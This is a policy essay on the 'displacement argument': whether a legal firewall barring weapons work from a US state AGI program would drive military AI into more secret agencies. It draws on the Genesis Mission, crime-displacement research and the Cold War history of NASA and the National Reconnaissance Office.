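# Does barring weapons work from a civilian AGI program push military AI into secrecy? The displacement argument

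## Civilian firewalls and state AI programs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any kind of mental work at least as well as people can. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems today, but since 2024 an official US commission has called for a federal program to reach AGI first, and others have predicted that the government will eventually run one. If it does, someone will have to decide whether the program may also design weapons. One option is to forbid this by law, and the displacement argument is an objection to doing so.

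A state AI program is one in which a government decides whether and when to train advanced AI, and acquires the result. Regulation does not count, however strict. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), the write-up of a forecasting workshop, uses this definition and gives two examples of what falls outside it. In one, the White House gets daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the President does not intervene and the company releases the system itself. In the other, companies must give the government a copy of any model with military importance, but officials have no part in the training. In a state AI program, a company can still do all the hands-on work and even keep a copy, as long as officials decide when to start and stop and can use their own copy as they see fit.

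### Proposals for a US program

The best-known proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously in November 2024. The report's first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that puts government defense orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

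The Commissioners' definition of AGI is slightly inconsistent. They want systems as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, but add that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. More importantly here, the recommendation leaves open which department would run the program, who would choose the uses of the finished system, and whether the program should include weapons work.

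In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI and the discovery of Chinese spying on the leading laboratories to convince Washington to act. He then expects the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks this would not require literal nationalization and expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

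Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane course. His reasons are mostly military. He expects far-superhuman AI to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, doubts that any company could protect such a system from a determined foreign intelligence service, and does not want a CEO to hold that much power. He therefore expects the program to be "integrally a defense project". Civilian uses would follow once the emergency had passed, as Boeing built bombers for the Air Force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

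If he is right about the motive, a ban on weapons work would remove the main reason for having the program. Whether he is right is very uncertain, and no such program exists as of late 2026, though the period in which he predicted one has not ended.

Safety-focused writing on state AI programs has mostly dealt with issues other than weapons work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features to make a government-run program less dangerous, without judging whether such a program is a good idea. They include a board with binding authority over the training of new models and a procedure for emergency pauses, but not a bar on weapons work.

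### Two forms of firewall

A civilian firewall is a rule, in law or in an agency's structure, that keeps weapons and other military work out of a state AI program. An integrated program has no such rule and does civilian and military work under one authority.

Congress can bar a program from weapons work in its founding statute, as it did in the Space Act of 1958, which created NASA and reserved weapons development and military operations for the Department of Defense. This kind of firewall limits what the program may do, no matter who runs it.

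In an organizational firewall, Congress or the President gives the military work to a separate agency with its own head, budget and staff, and relies on that separation to do what a prohibition would otherwise do. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear warheads, is a partial example. It sits inside the Department of Energy, whose other offices fund civilian science, but it is semi-autonomous, with its own administrator and budget request. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, put the fiscal 2027 request at $32.8 billion in his *Testimony Statement* (2026) to a House subcommittee. The separation makes clear who is responsible for the warheads, but it does not stop the two sides of the department from sharing computers, data or research.

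Either form is harder to apply to AI than to rockets or warheads, because the same model can help a chemist look for a drug and an engineer design a warhead casing. A charter that bars weapons projects might still allow the program to give its finished model to the Pentagon, which could adapt it elsewhere, so drafters would have to address transfers too. They would also have to decide what counts as military research. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a scholar at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, told Scientific American that work on particle accelerators or advanced factories always has other applications (*Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, 2026).

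### Forecasts of military control

At the 2025 workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours to estimate how likely a state AI program is and who would run it. Each participant gave a private numerical estimate with reasons, saw everyone else's, looked at data on past technologies, discussed the question with the group and then revised their estimate. They did not have to reach a consensus.

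The organizers avoided the word AGI and asked about an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. If a developer in the United States builds the first such system by the end of 2035, participants put the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it at 34% on average, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, and gave a single government laboratory 4%.

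They then estimated who would control the project if there is one, giving a 46% chance to the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency and 54% to a civilian part of government. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 16% chance of a military-run program and an 18% chance of a civilian-run one, with private development accounting for the rest.

Several participants shared the same reasons for expecting military control. Four said that national security would be the main motive for such a project, so a national security agency would probably house it. Three pointed to the Pentagon's large budget and the bipartisan support for funding it. The reasons to doubt it each came from a single participant. A project inside the Pentagon might look bad. It might also shut out foreign nationals, who make up a good part of the staff at the leading companies. The Department of Energy has more supercomputers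 than the Pentagon. Officials might set the project up in such a hurry that they bypass the usual chain of command. Finally, the first such system might not be military at all, and the Pentagon might be more likely to control a later version tuned for military use. In that scenario, a civilian program and a military one would exist side by side even without a firewall.

Eleven people's guesses deserve limited weight, and the 46% is the less reliable of the two figures. Several participants at first missed that the question assumed a government project, so their early answers were invalid. The group also never saw the most relevant historical data. When the organizers later sorted their past cases by who had been in charge, a simple average across the categories gave a 77% chance of military or intelligence control. Eight of the eleven had slightly raised their estimates on the main question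 after seeing historical data, and they might have raised this one too.

More fundamentally, the 54% is not a forecast of firewalls, because a civilian-run program can still design warheads. The organizers' own example of a civilian agency is the Department of Energy, whose NNSA oversees warhead design. A firewalled program is only one kind of civilian-run program, so its probability on these estimates is at most about 18%, and presumably a good deal lower.

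### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has to a state AI program today belongs to the Department of Energy. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order printed in the Federal Register that compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. Researchers are to use it to train foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for particular sciences, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

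Genesis only partly fits the definition of a state AI program. Officials decide what to train on the platform, but the order does not mention AGI, and the models it describes are specialized. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still decide when to train the most capable general systems. The Pentagon has its own contracts with AI companies.

The Genesis Mission order does not bar weapons work or name the NNSA, although it counts "national security sites" among the resources to draw on. Over the following months, the Department of Energy described the weapons role more explicitly. On the day of the order, the department listed national security as one of three aims and mentioned the "safety and reliability" of the nuclear stockpile in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). A week later, in *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis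 Mission* (2025), the NNSA asked AI developers for ideas and described its part as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". The department then published its first list of research problems, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), and in one of the 26 entries it promised "a revolution in weapons design and production".

Scientific American counted seven of those 26 as concerning nuclear weapons and national security. Some of the seven are about tracing smuggled nuclear material or detecting another country's secret weapons program, which is not weapons work in the ordinary sense. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told the magazine that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a launch.

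GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported that the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, and other agencies joined the program in July 2026, and that its list of challenges grew from 26 to 33. The new list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission: National Science & Technology Challenges*, has an entry on cures for childhood cancer and another under which Energy and War will together use AI to design components and full systems for conventional and nuclear weapons, with the goal of cutting development from years to months. These are plans, and how much weapons design the program's AI has actually done is not public. Still, the weapons entry is strong evidence about the program's rules, because a program with a civilian firewall could not include it.

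Genesis does have some organizational separation. *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA* (Salem 2026) reports that the NNSA named its own head for the mission in January 2026. The agency also has its own cloud system for classified nuclear weapons data, which it will use for Genesis work. When it announced that system in June, Williams told an audience in Washington that his job was running "the dark side" of the mission, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). This separation is not a firewall, because secrecy rules limit who may see the work rather than what the program may do. In the terms above, Genesis is an integrated program with a classified wing, since its civilian and military sides still share infrastructure. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges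 Team* fact sheet describes the platform as joining the data, models and production of both.

The Genesis Mission is also modest compared with what Aschenbrenner had in mind. More than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support. A year after the order, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reported that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft bill would cap Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. A stopgap law keeps the department's funding at fiscal 2026 levels until December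 11. Williams asked for $910 million for the NNSA's weapons simulation and computing program alone, nearly twice the Senate's proposed cap.

### The displacement argument

The current American program has no firewall, and the leading proposals do not ask for one. The displacement argument is a reason to hesitate before asking Congress to add one, even for someone who wants to keep AGI out of weapons work. No author seems to have set out this argument for AI under that name, so the version here is a reconstruction. According to the argument, a civilian firewall moves the military AI work a government wants into separate programs that are more secret and answer to fewer outsiders, without reducing the amount of that work. The public could then have less say over military AI than if the weapons work had stayed inside the civilian program.

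## The displacement argument, premise by premise

Written out as a list, the argument has four premises:

1. The state wants military AI whether or not its civilian program may build it.
2. If the civilian program may not build it, the state can get the means elsewhere.
3. Military work done elsewhere is more secret, and outsiders have less power over it.
4. This is worse than keeping the military work inside the civilian program.

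The argument needs all four premises to conclude that a civilian firewall does more harm than good. If the state lost interest in military AI once its program could not build it, or stayed interested but could not find the chips or researchers for a second program, the firewall would work as its supporters hope. If the state did build a second program, and outsiders could watch it as well as they could have watched the first, the firewall would only have moved the work, which might be wasteful but would not be dangerous. Even if the second program were more secret, the firewall could still be worth having for the other things it protects.

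### Demand

There is little doubt that the United States wants military AI in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that he needs a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous weapons, as SecurityWeek reported. He was explaining the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, Anthropic's CEO told the Secretary of Defense in February that the company would not supply the military without assurances that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons outside human control. The Pentagon refused, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products. The dispute is only a loose parallel to a firewall, because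 a company's terms of sale are not an act of Congress. But it is some evidence of demand, since the Pentagon gave up the supplier to keep its freedom to pursue both uses.

The best objection is that demand for military AI depends partly on supply. Weapons designers who share a program with the country's best AI researchers will think of projects that nobody would have set up a separate office to pursue. A firewall prevents those projects, so the premise is true of only some military work.

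It is also unclear who "the state" is. The Congress that passes a firewall also votes on the Pentagon's budget. If members pass it because they want less military AI, they can refuse to fund the same work elsewhere. If they pass it because they want a different agency to do the work, they intend the displacement.

### Means

The argument that the state can go elsewhere depends on civilian and military AI being similar. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes the gap between them as unusually small, so that militaries can easily repurpose civilian advances. The Anthropic ban was a rough test of this. By August, officials were claiming that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude now ran on other companies' frontier models (those near the limit of what AI can do). An official also said that the Pentagon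 had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both claims come from a department that was defending its ban, but if they are roughly right, the military replaced a major supplier in about half a year.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps defend military networks, is a more important exception for the argument. It kept using Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. So the Pentagon could switch companies when several sold comparable models, but was unwilling to give up a model that was well ahead of the others.

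A successful state AI program would be well ahead too, since that is the purpose of having one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* that a centralized program might also take up so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else could train frontier models, in effect banning outside development without a law. This is the most serious objection to the premise, because a separate military program would then have no comparable model to use and no means of building one.

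The objection is much weaker if the charter lets the program hand its finished model to the Pentagon. Even if the charter forbade that, the program could still help the military. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, note that powerful AI would presumably speed up research in general. A state could then exploit the resulting inventions without using the AI itself.

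### Secrecy

A special access program is a classified US program with tighter limits on who may know about it than its classification level requires. Patell and Guest think new weapons derived from powerful AI might end up in such programs. Some of these programs have "waived" status, which lets the Secretary of Defense leave certain information out of the regular reports to Congress. The Secretary then has to inform only four people on each of the defense and intelligence committees: the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff director and a security manager. Patell and Guest suggest the Pentagon could rule out waived status for anything derived from AI.

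The Pentagon has also sharply cut back its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of harm to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Work that a firewall pushed into the Pentagon today would therefore probably face fewer safeguards than it would have a few years ago.

But an integrated program would keep its weapons work secret too, as the Genesis Mission already does. The relevant comparison is between a classified Pentagon office and a classified wing of a civilian agency, which are much more alike than a classified office and an open laboratory. A defender of the premise can reply that the wing would share a director and a budget with the open part of the program, so more people from outside the weapons world would have some claim to know about it. That may be right, but the difference in oversight would be too modest to support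 the argument.

### Comparing the outcomes

Someone could accept everything up to this point and still want the firewall, because more secret work is not always more harmful work. A separate program with weaker models and fewer researchers might produce less dangerous weapons, or produce them later. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, describes a similar kind of displacement in crime, which it calls "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than the original.

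A more basic objection is that a firewall has benefits unrelated to weapons oversight. It might help the program recruit foreign researchers and make it less alarming to rival governments. It also denies weapons designers direct access to what may be the most capable AI system in the world. If these benefits are large, they justify some displacement.

### Displacement, coexistence and cover

A secret military program next to an open civilian one can look like displacement even when it has another cause. Suppose the United States founds a Federal AI Laboratory and Congress later bars it from working on weapons.

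Suppose forty of the Laboratory's staff are building software to steer swarms of drones when the ban takes effect. The Air Force opens its own office, hires thirty of them and takes over the budget. This is displacement, because the work would have stayed at the Laboratory without the ban.

Suppose instead that the Air Force had opened its drone office two years before the Laboratory existed and never meant to give it up. In this case, called coexistence, the ban does not affect the drone work. A visitor a year later would see the same thing as after displacement, an open laboratory and a secret office, but repealing the ban would not bring any work back into the Laboratory.

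Finally, suppose the Air Force trains its drone software on the Laboratory's supercomputers and books the time as weather research. When a senator or a foreign diplomat asks about it, officials cite the ban as proof that the Laboratory has nothing to do with weapons. The ban did not create the drone work, but it serves as cover by making the denial more believable.

Criminologists also separate displacement from crime that would have happened anyway. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses the word only for changes that offenders make to keep offending when their opportunities shrink. By that definition, the Air Force office that already existed is not an example of displacement.

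The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Repealing a firewall might undo displacement, but it would do nothing about coexistence, and in a case of cover it would remove only one of the possible excuses. Inspections are a better remedy for cover, but they would have to be intrusive. Patell and Guest point out that a worried rival would need to believe the United States has no highly capable AI systems the rival does not know about. A civilian charter alone would do little to establish that. Doing so might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centers.

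These categories can also overlap, because a displaced program might later use the civilian one as cover. But much military AI in the United States today is a case of coexistence. A firewall around the Genesis Mission would leave the Pentagon's own contracts with AI companies in place. It would displace at most the weapons work that the Department of Energy and its partners plan to do inside the mission.

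### A measure

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much work moves and how much worse it becomes. An inequality makes this explicit. M is the amount of military work the state wants with or without a firewall. The displacement rate, d, is the barred work that reappears elsewhere, as a share of M. Each unit of work does harm h_in inside the civilian program and h_out outside it. An integrated program would also bring in some extra military work, equal to g times M. B is the firewall's other benefits, in the same units as the harm.

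With a firewall, military work does harm of d × h_out × M. Without one, it does harm of (1 + g) × h_in × M, and the country also loses B. So the firewall does net harm when

d × h_out × M > (1 + g) × h_in × M + B

Dividing both sides by h_out × M gives the break-even displacement rate, above which the firewall does more harm than good. Suppose M is 100 and each unit does harm of 1 inside and 2 outside.

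| Extra work invited (g) | Other benefits (B) | Harm inside, plus benefits lost | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 170 | 0.85 |

In the simplest case, the firewall backfires if more than 50% of the work moves. If an integrated program would have attracted 50% more work, the threshold rises to 75%. Adding 20 units of other benefits from the firewall raises it to 85%.

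These numbers are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If work outside is only 1.5 times as harmful as work inside, the break-even rate in the last row rises to about 1.13, and the firewall is better even if all the wanted work moves. If work outside is four times as harmful, the rate falls to about 0.43. Much of the disagreement about firewalls is therefore probably about the ratio of h_out to h_in, which reflects the difference in oversight.

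The displacement rate can also exceed 1. Once a separate program exists with its own budget, its director and contractors have reasons to ask for more work than the state originally wanted. The program may also duplicate work that a single program would have done once.

The inequality assumes that all of M would happen inside the civilian program if there were no firewall. Any part that would happen in a separate program anyway does the same harm with or without one, so it should not count toward M. This is a problem for the argument, because the easier it is for the military to get AI elsewhere, the more likely it is to have its own program regardless, and the less there is for a firewall to displace.

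Treating harm as proportional to the number of projects is also crude, because one disastrous weapon could do more harm than a hundred minor ones. And some military work, such as patching the Pentagon's networks, may do more good than harm. If so, moving it somewhere worse would cause a kind of loss that the inequality doesn't include.

### How much crime moves

No one has measured d for a firewall around an AI program, but criminologists have spent decades on the similar question of whether offenders just go somewhere else when the police guard one street or a shop locks up its stock.

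Crime prevention measures usually do not displace crime, or displace only part of it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that change the circumstances in which people commit crimes rather than the people themselves. They concluded that displacement is the exception, and that where it does occur it tends to be smaller than the gains. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that evaluators looked for displacement 572 times and found it 146 times, or 26%. In 152 cases, or 27%, they found that crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

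The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, so it does not measure how much crime moved. Better evidence on that comes from a subset of 13 studies with enough data to estimate net effects on nearby areas. When crime moved to neighboring areas in those studies, the amount was on average less than the amount prevented, which corresponds to a d below 1.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) combined 65 studies of extra policing at small, high-crime places. It found that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there, although many of the studies had not checked. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered larger areas and found no significant overall evidence of either effect.

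*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, CREST's review of studies published up to March 2021, reports displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that checked for it (55%). That looks worse than Guerette and Bowers's result, but CREST counted studies, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, and a study that makes several checks has several chances to find displacement. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, and warns that many of the studies had weak designs. It advises practitioners to compare the harm a measure produces with the harm it prevents, which is the same comparison as in the inequality above.

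The main evidence on the other side is an experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021). Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. They estimated that crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but also found that crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. According to Braga and colleagues, the extra patrols moved more property crime to nearby streets than they removed from the patrolled ones, which would put d above 1, though the direct reductions were small and uncertain.

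Bogotá may be the better guide to military AI because of the kind of crime that moved. In a working-paper version of the study, Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also lists motivation as one of three factors that largely determine displacement, along with the offender's familiarity with other targets and the opportunities available elsewhere. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, but a career criminal may well do so. Like the career criminal, a government that believes it is in an arms race has a lasting motive. Its defense department also already knows how to buy AI and has several companies to buy from.

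An even larger difference is that the police are trying to stop burglary everywhere, while a government with a firewall can still pay for the same work elsewhere. The crime research is therefore good evidence that displacement is neither inevitable nor total, but it gives little reason to expect a low d when a government is determined to have the weapons.

Displacement is also hard to detect in both fields. The Center warns that studies may undercount it because offenders may move to jurisdictions that supply no data or switch to crimes that are harder to detect. A secret weapons program would be even harder to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, includes among its open questions how large the risk of secret AI projects is and how governments could detect them. A low measured d for military AI could mean that the displaced program was well hidden.

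### Four tests for a precedent

History offers some evidence that crime statistics cannot. The possible precedents include the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret spy-satellite agency that operated alongside NASA, the rocket programs of the Army and the Air Force, and cases in which someone barred military work that was already under way. Four questions help to decide whether a case like these supports the displacement argument:

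1. Did the separate program start after the bar?
2. Did money or staff move to it from the barred program?
3. Did oversight of the work fall?
4. What would have happened without the bar?

A military program that began years before the bar is a case of coexistence, at least at the start. One that began a few months before is harder to judge, because officials can see a ban coming and act before it takes effect. A program that began after the bar is also weak evidence of displacement, since the military may have been about to set it up for other reasons. Transfers of people and money are better evidence, especially if the barred program shrank as the new one grew. We can also use them to estimate roughly how much work moved, and so to estimate d.

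Whether the bar reduced oversight depends on how the secret program compares with the same military work before the bar, or with how that work would have run inside an integrated program, not with the civilian program beside it. If the work was already just as secret, the bar did not make it less accountable, even if the bar did move it.

The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is what would have happened without the bar. Useful evidence includes budget requests and plans from before the bar, internal arguments over which agency should do the work, and similar military projects that no bar affected. If those projects also ended up in separate secret programs, the bar probably made little difference to where the work went.

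## NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office

During the Cold War the United States had an open civilian space agency, NASA, and a secret one, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), whose existence the government did not admit until 1992. Most of the evidence suggests that the two programs coexisted, although the displacement argument would also predict this pattern. The secret satellite work began before NASA did, and officials hid it for reasons that had little to do with NASA's charter.

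### The Air Force satellite

The Air Force had studied satellites since 1946, and by the mid-1950s it had a formal requirement for one that could watch a potential enemy prepare for war. It called the project Weapon System 117L (WS-117L). In April 1956 the project's managers finished a full development plan for a working system by 1963. They needed $39.1 million for the first year but initially received $3 million, according to an internal history that the National Reconnaissance Office completed in 1987.

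A military satellite faced political and legal obstacles as well as financial ones. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration had agreed to launch a scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort, and decided to use no military hardware for it. Presidential advisers who wanted to keep this "space for peace" policy were reluctant to back an openly military satellite. Nobody knew whether international law allowed one country to send a satellite over another.

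In the summer of 1957 Colonel Frederic Oder, who ran WS-117L, suggested a way around both problems, which he called "Second Story". The Air Force would publicly cancel WS-117L and announce a scientific satellite, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly revived the reconnaissance work behind it. On September 10 Oder's commander, General Bernard Schriever, signed a letter recommending the public part of the plan, the conversion to a scientific satellite. Oder later co-wrote the 1987 history and may have overstated the importance of his own idea. But Schriever signed the letter before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, and more than a year before NASA opened.

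Schriever's superiors were lukewarm about Second Story. Sputnik then brought WS-117L the money it had lacked, along with publicity. The project was classified, but its existence was not secret, and newspapers were soon calling it "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky". R. Cargill Hall writes in *The NRO at Forty* that the coverage distressed President Eisenhower, who insisted on absolute secrecy in intelligence matters.

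One WS-117L design would scan its photographs on board and radio them down, and another would drop the exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. Two of Eisenhower's advisers, James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Edwin Land, head of Polaroid, doubted that the radioed images would show enough detail. In December 1957 they met at the White House with Schriever and Richard Bissell, the CIA official who had run the U-2 spy plane project, and the group agreed to split off the film-return satellite and build it as fast as possible.

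Eisenhower approved the new program, CORONA, in early February 1958. *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* (Berkowitz, 2011) gives the date as February 8, while the National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA* gives February 7. The Air Force pretended to cancel film return, and a small CIA-Air Force team under Bissell then took it over in secret. According to Kenneth Greer's history of the program, which the CIA (1995) declassified and reprinted, the contractors received real cancellation notices and were furious, and only then did a few people at each company learn that the work would go on. The White House approved the detailed proposal in April without putting anything in writing, and the only original record is reportedly a note that the CIA's deputy director wrote on the back of an envelope.

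Historians disagree about where the film-return idea came from. Most have treated it as part of WS-117L from before Sputnik. Dienesch (*Eyeing the Red Storm*, 2016) argues that it emerged in early 1956 as a proposal for a second satellite program and joined WS-117L later. Both accounts date the idea to well before anyone drafted NASA's charter.

### What the Space Act says

Planning for a civilian space agency overlapped with planning for CORONA, and Killian was central to both. Eisenhower had made him his science adviser in November 1957. According to *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan 2023), Killian had recommended by mid-December separating civilian from military space work and giving the civilian work to a new agency. Eisenhower agreed but did not announce it. Finan, whose father oversaw the drafting of the administration's bill,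 says that Eisenhower already believed strongly in civilian control, and cites a NASA historian who thought the President was unwilling to give the Pentagon another huge and expensive enterprise.

Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29, 1958, and NASA opened on October 1. The act, available as NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), declares that the country's activities in space should be peaceful and puts a civilian agency in charge of them. However, it makes the Department of Defense responsible for directing "activities peculiar to or primarily associated with the development of weapons systems, military operations ...", including research needed for defense. The President decides which agency is responsible for an activity.

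In this clause, Congress assumed that the Pentagon would have a space program and gave it a legal right to one. The clause does not ban or limit military work in space, and if any of that work did move because of the Act, Congress intended it to.

The Act also let NASA and the defense agencies work closely together despite their separation. One of its stated objectives is for NASA to give the defense agencies any discoveries of military value, and for them to share useful discoveries in return. The President could let both sides work on the same activity. Military officers could serve at NASA on loan, and departments could transfer space vehicles to or from NASA without payment. NASA and the defense agencies had to keep each other "fully and currently informed" through a joint committee.

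The word "primarily" also left NASA free to work on projects with a secondary military use. James David (2015) notes in *NASA's Secret Relationships*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, that NASA's aeronautics centers continued to help build virtually all American military aircraft and some of their weapons, and did much of this work openly. So NASA's firewall was weak, and it applied mainly to who directed a project.

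### From CORONA to the NRO

A rocket launch is too loud and visible to hide, so the CORONA team needed a public explanation for a long series of satellites that would fly low over the poles and drop capsules near Hawaii. Its first idea was to describe the launches as an experimental part of WS-117L. By August 1958 this no longer seemed safe, because the press had identified WS-117L as a reconnaissance project. On December 3 the government instead announced "Discoverer", a program to test space vehicles and study conditions in orbit, including their effects on live animals.

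To make the cover story believable, the planners prepared five biomedical vehicles and scheduled three for launch, the first two with mice and the third with a primate. They tried only one animal flight, and it failed. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then supervised military space projects, also supplied two scientific payloads for Discoverer flights. NASA had been open for two months when Discoverer was announced, but the Defense Department provided CORONA's scientific cover.

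The first twelve CORONA missions failed. The thirteenth worked but carried no film. The fourteenth, in August 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory and brought back more film than the U-2 had produced in all its flights. The Navy had launched its own secret satellite, GRAB, that June. It carried a receiver for signals from Soviet air defense radars and an instrument that measured the sun's radiation, which was the satellite's public purpose.

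On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Late that August, Eisenhower took what remained of WS-117L, by then renamed Samos, out of the Air Force chain of command. He gave it to a small office under Joseph Charyk, the civilian Under Secretary of the Air Force, who reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. On September 6, 1961, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, turned Charyk's office into the NRO and made it responsible for all satellite reconnaissance and overflights. The NRO took over CORONA at once and GRAB the following year. McNamara's directive also made the NRO's existence a secret, and its name stayed classified for many years.

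President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States took photographs from space. The government did not acknowledge the NRO, founded in 1961, until September 18, 1992.

### Reasons for the secrecy

The NRO's histories attribute the secrecy to the politics of flying over the Soviet Union and to press coverage of WS-117L. They do not mention NASA's charter as a cause. Official historians have reasons to describe their agency's origins favorably, but these wrote after declassification, and the record of the 1950s supports them.

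Eisenhower had tried open reconnaissance first, proposing in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other from the air, but the Soviet government refused. In January 1956 the Air Force began releasing camera balloons to drift across Soviet territory. Eisenhower ended the program about a month later, after the Soviets displayed a captured payload and protested. He would not let military pilots fly the U-2 over the Soviet Union because, he wrote, that would legally be "an act of war". He assigned the project to the CIA, with help from the Air Force, and approved the aircraft in November 1954.

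CORONA copied this arrangement. Bissell again led the team, with the same Air Force officer, Osmond Ritland, as his partner. The CIA could use special contracting powers to keep the spending secret. The covert CIA-Air Force model was more than three years old when Eisenhower applied it to satellites.

According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, officials also feared that if Washington openly admitted to the satellites, Soviet leaders would go beyond protests and take political or military measures against them. Eisenhower personally approved each use of GRAB to intercept Soviet radar signals. Land and Killian believed that the reconnaissance office should be both civilian and secret, since an openly military satellite over Soviet territory might be provocative.

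The most promising argument for displacement rests on the "space for peace" policy of 1955, which predates NASA. The administration had promised that its first satellites would be peaceful, so an openly military one would have embarrassed it. The 1987 history says one advantage of Second Story was that it would not disturb the official peaceful theme. The public commitment to peaceful work therefore did give officials a reason to hide military work.

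That is a drawback of such commitments, and a firewall around an AI program might have a similar one. But the Air Force had always run WS-117L, so the policy did not move work out of a civilian program. The policy also mattered mainly because of the Soviet reaction to overflight. If the Soviets had accepted mutual inspection, the United States would have had much less to hide.

### Applying the four tests

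CORONA came too early to support the displacement argument. Eisenhower approved it more than five months before he signed the Space Act and almost eight months before NASA opened. The NRO came later, but McNamara built it mostly from programs that already existed.

There is little evidence that officials hid CORONA before a civilian agency could claim it, though this is possible in principle because Killian was planning both halves of the split in December 1957. Second Story is several months older than Killian's recommendation, and the people who chose secrecy in 1957 and 1958 talked about Soviet protests, newspapers and delays. Nobody seems to have proposed putting spy satellites in the new agency. The evidence is incomplete, though. On December 5 the Pentagon asked that officials discuss the new reconnaissance systems only in oral briefings, and the CIA's project files have no official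 records from the following months, when the President and his advisers made the main decisions.

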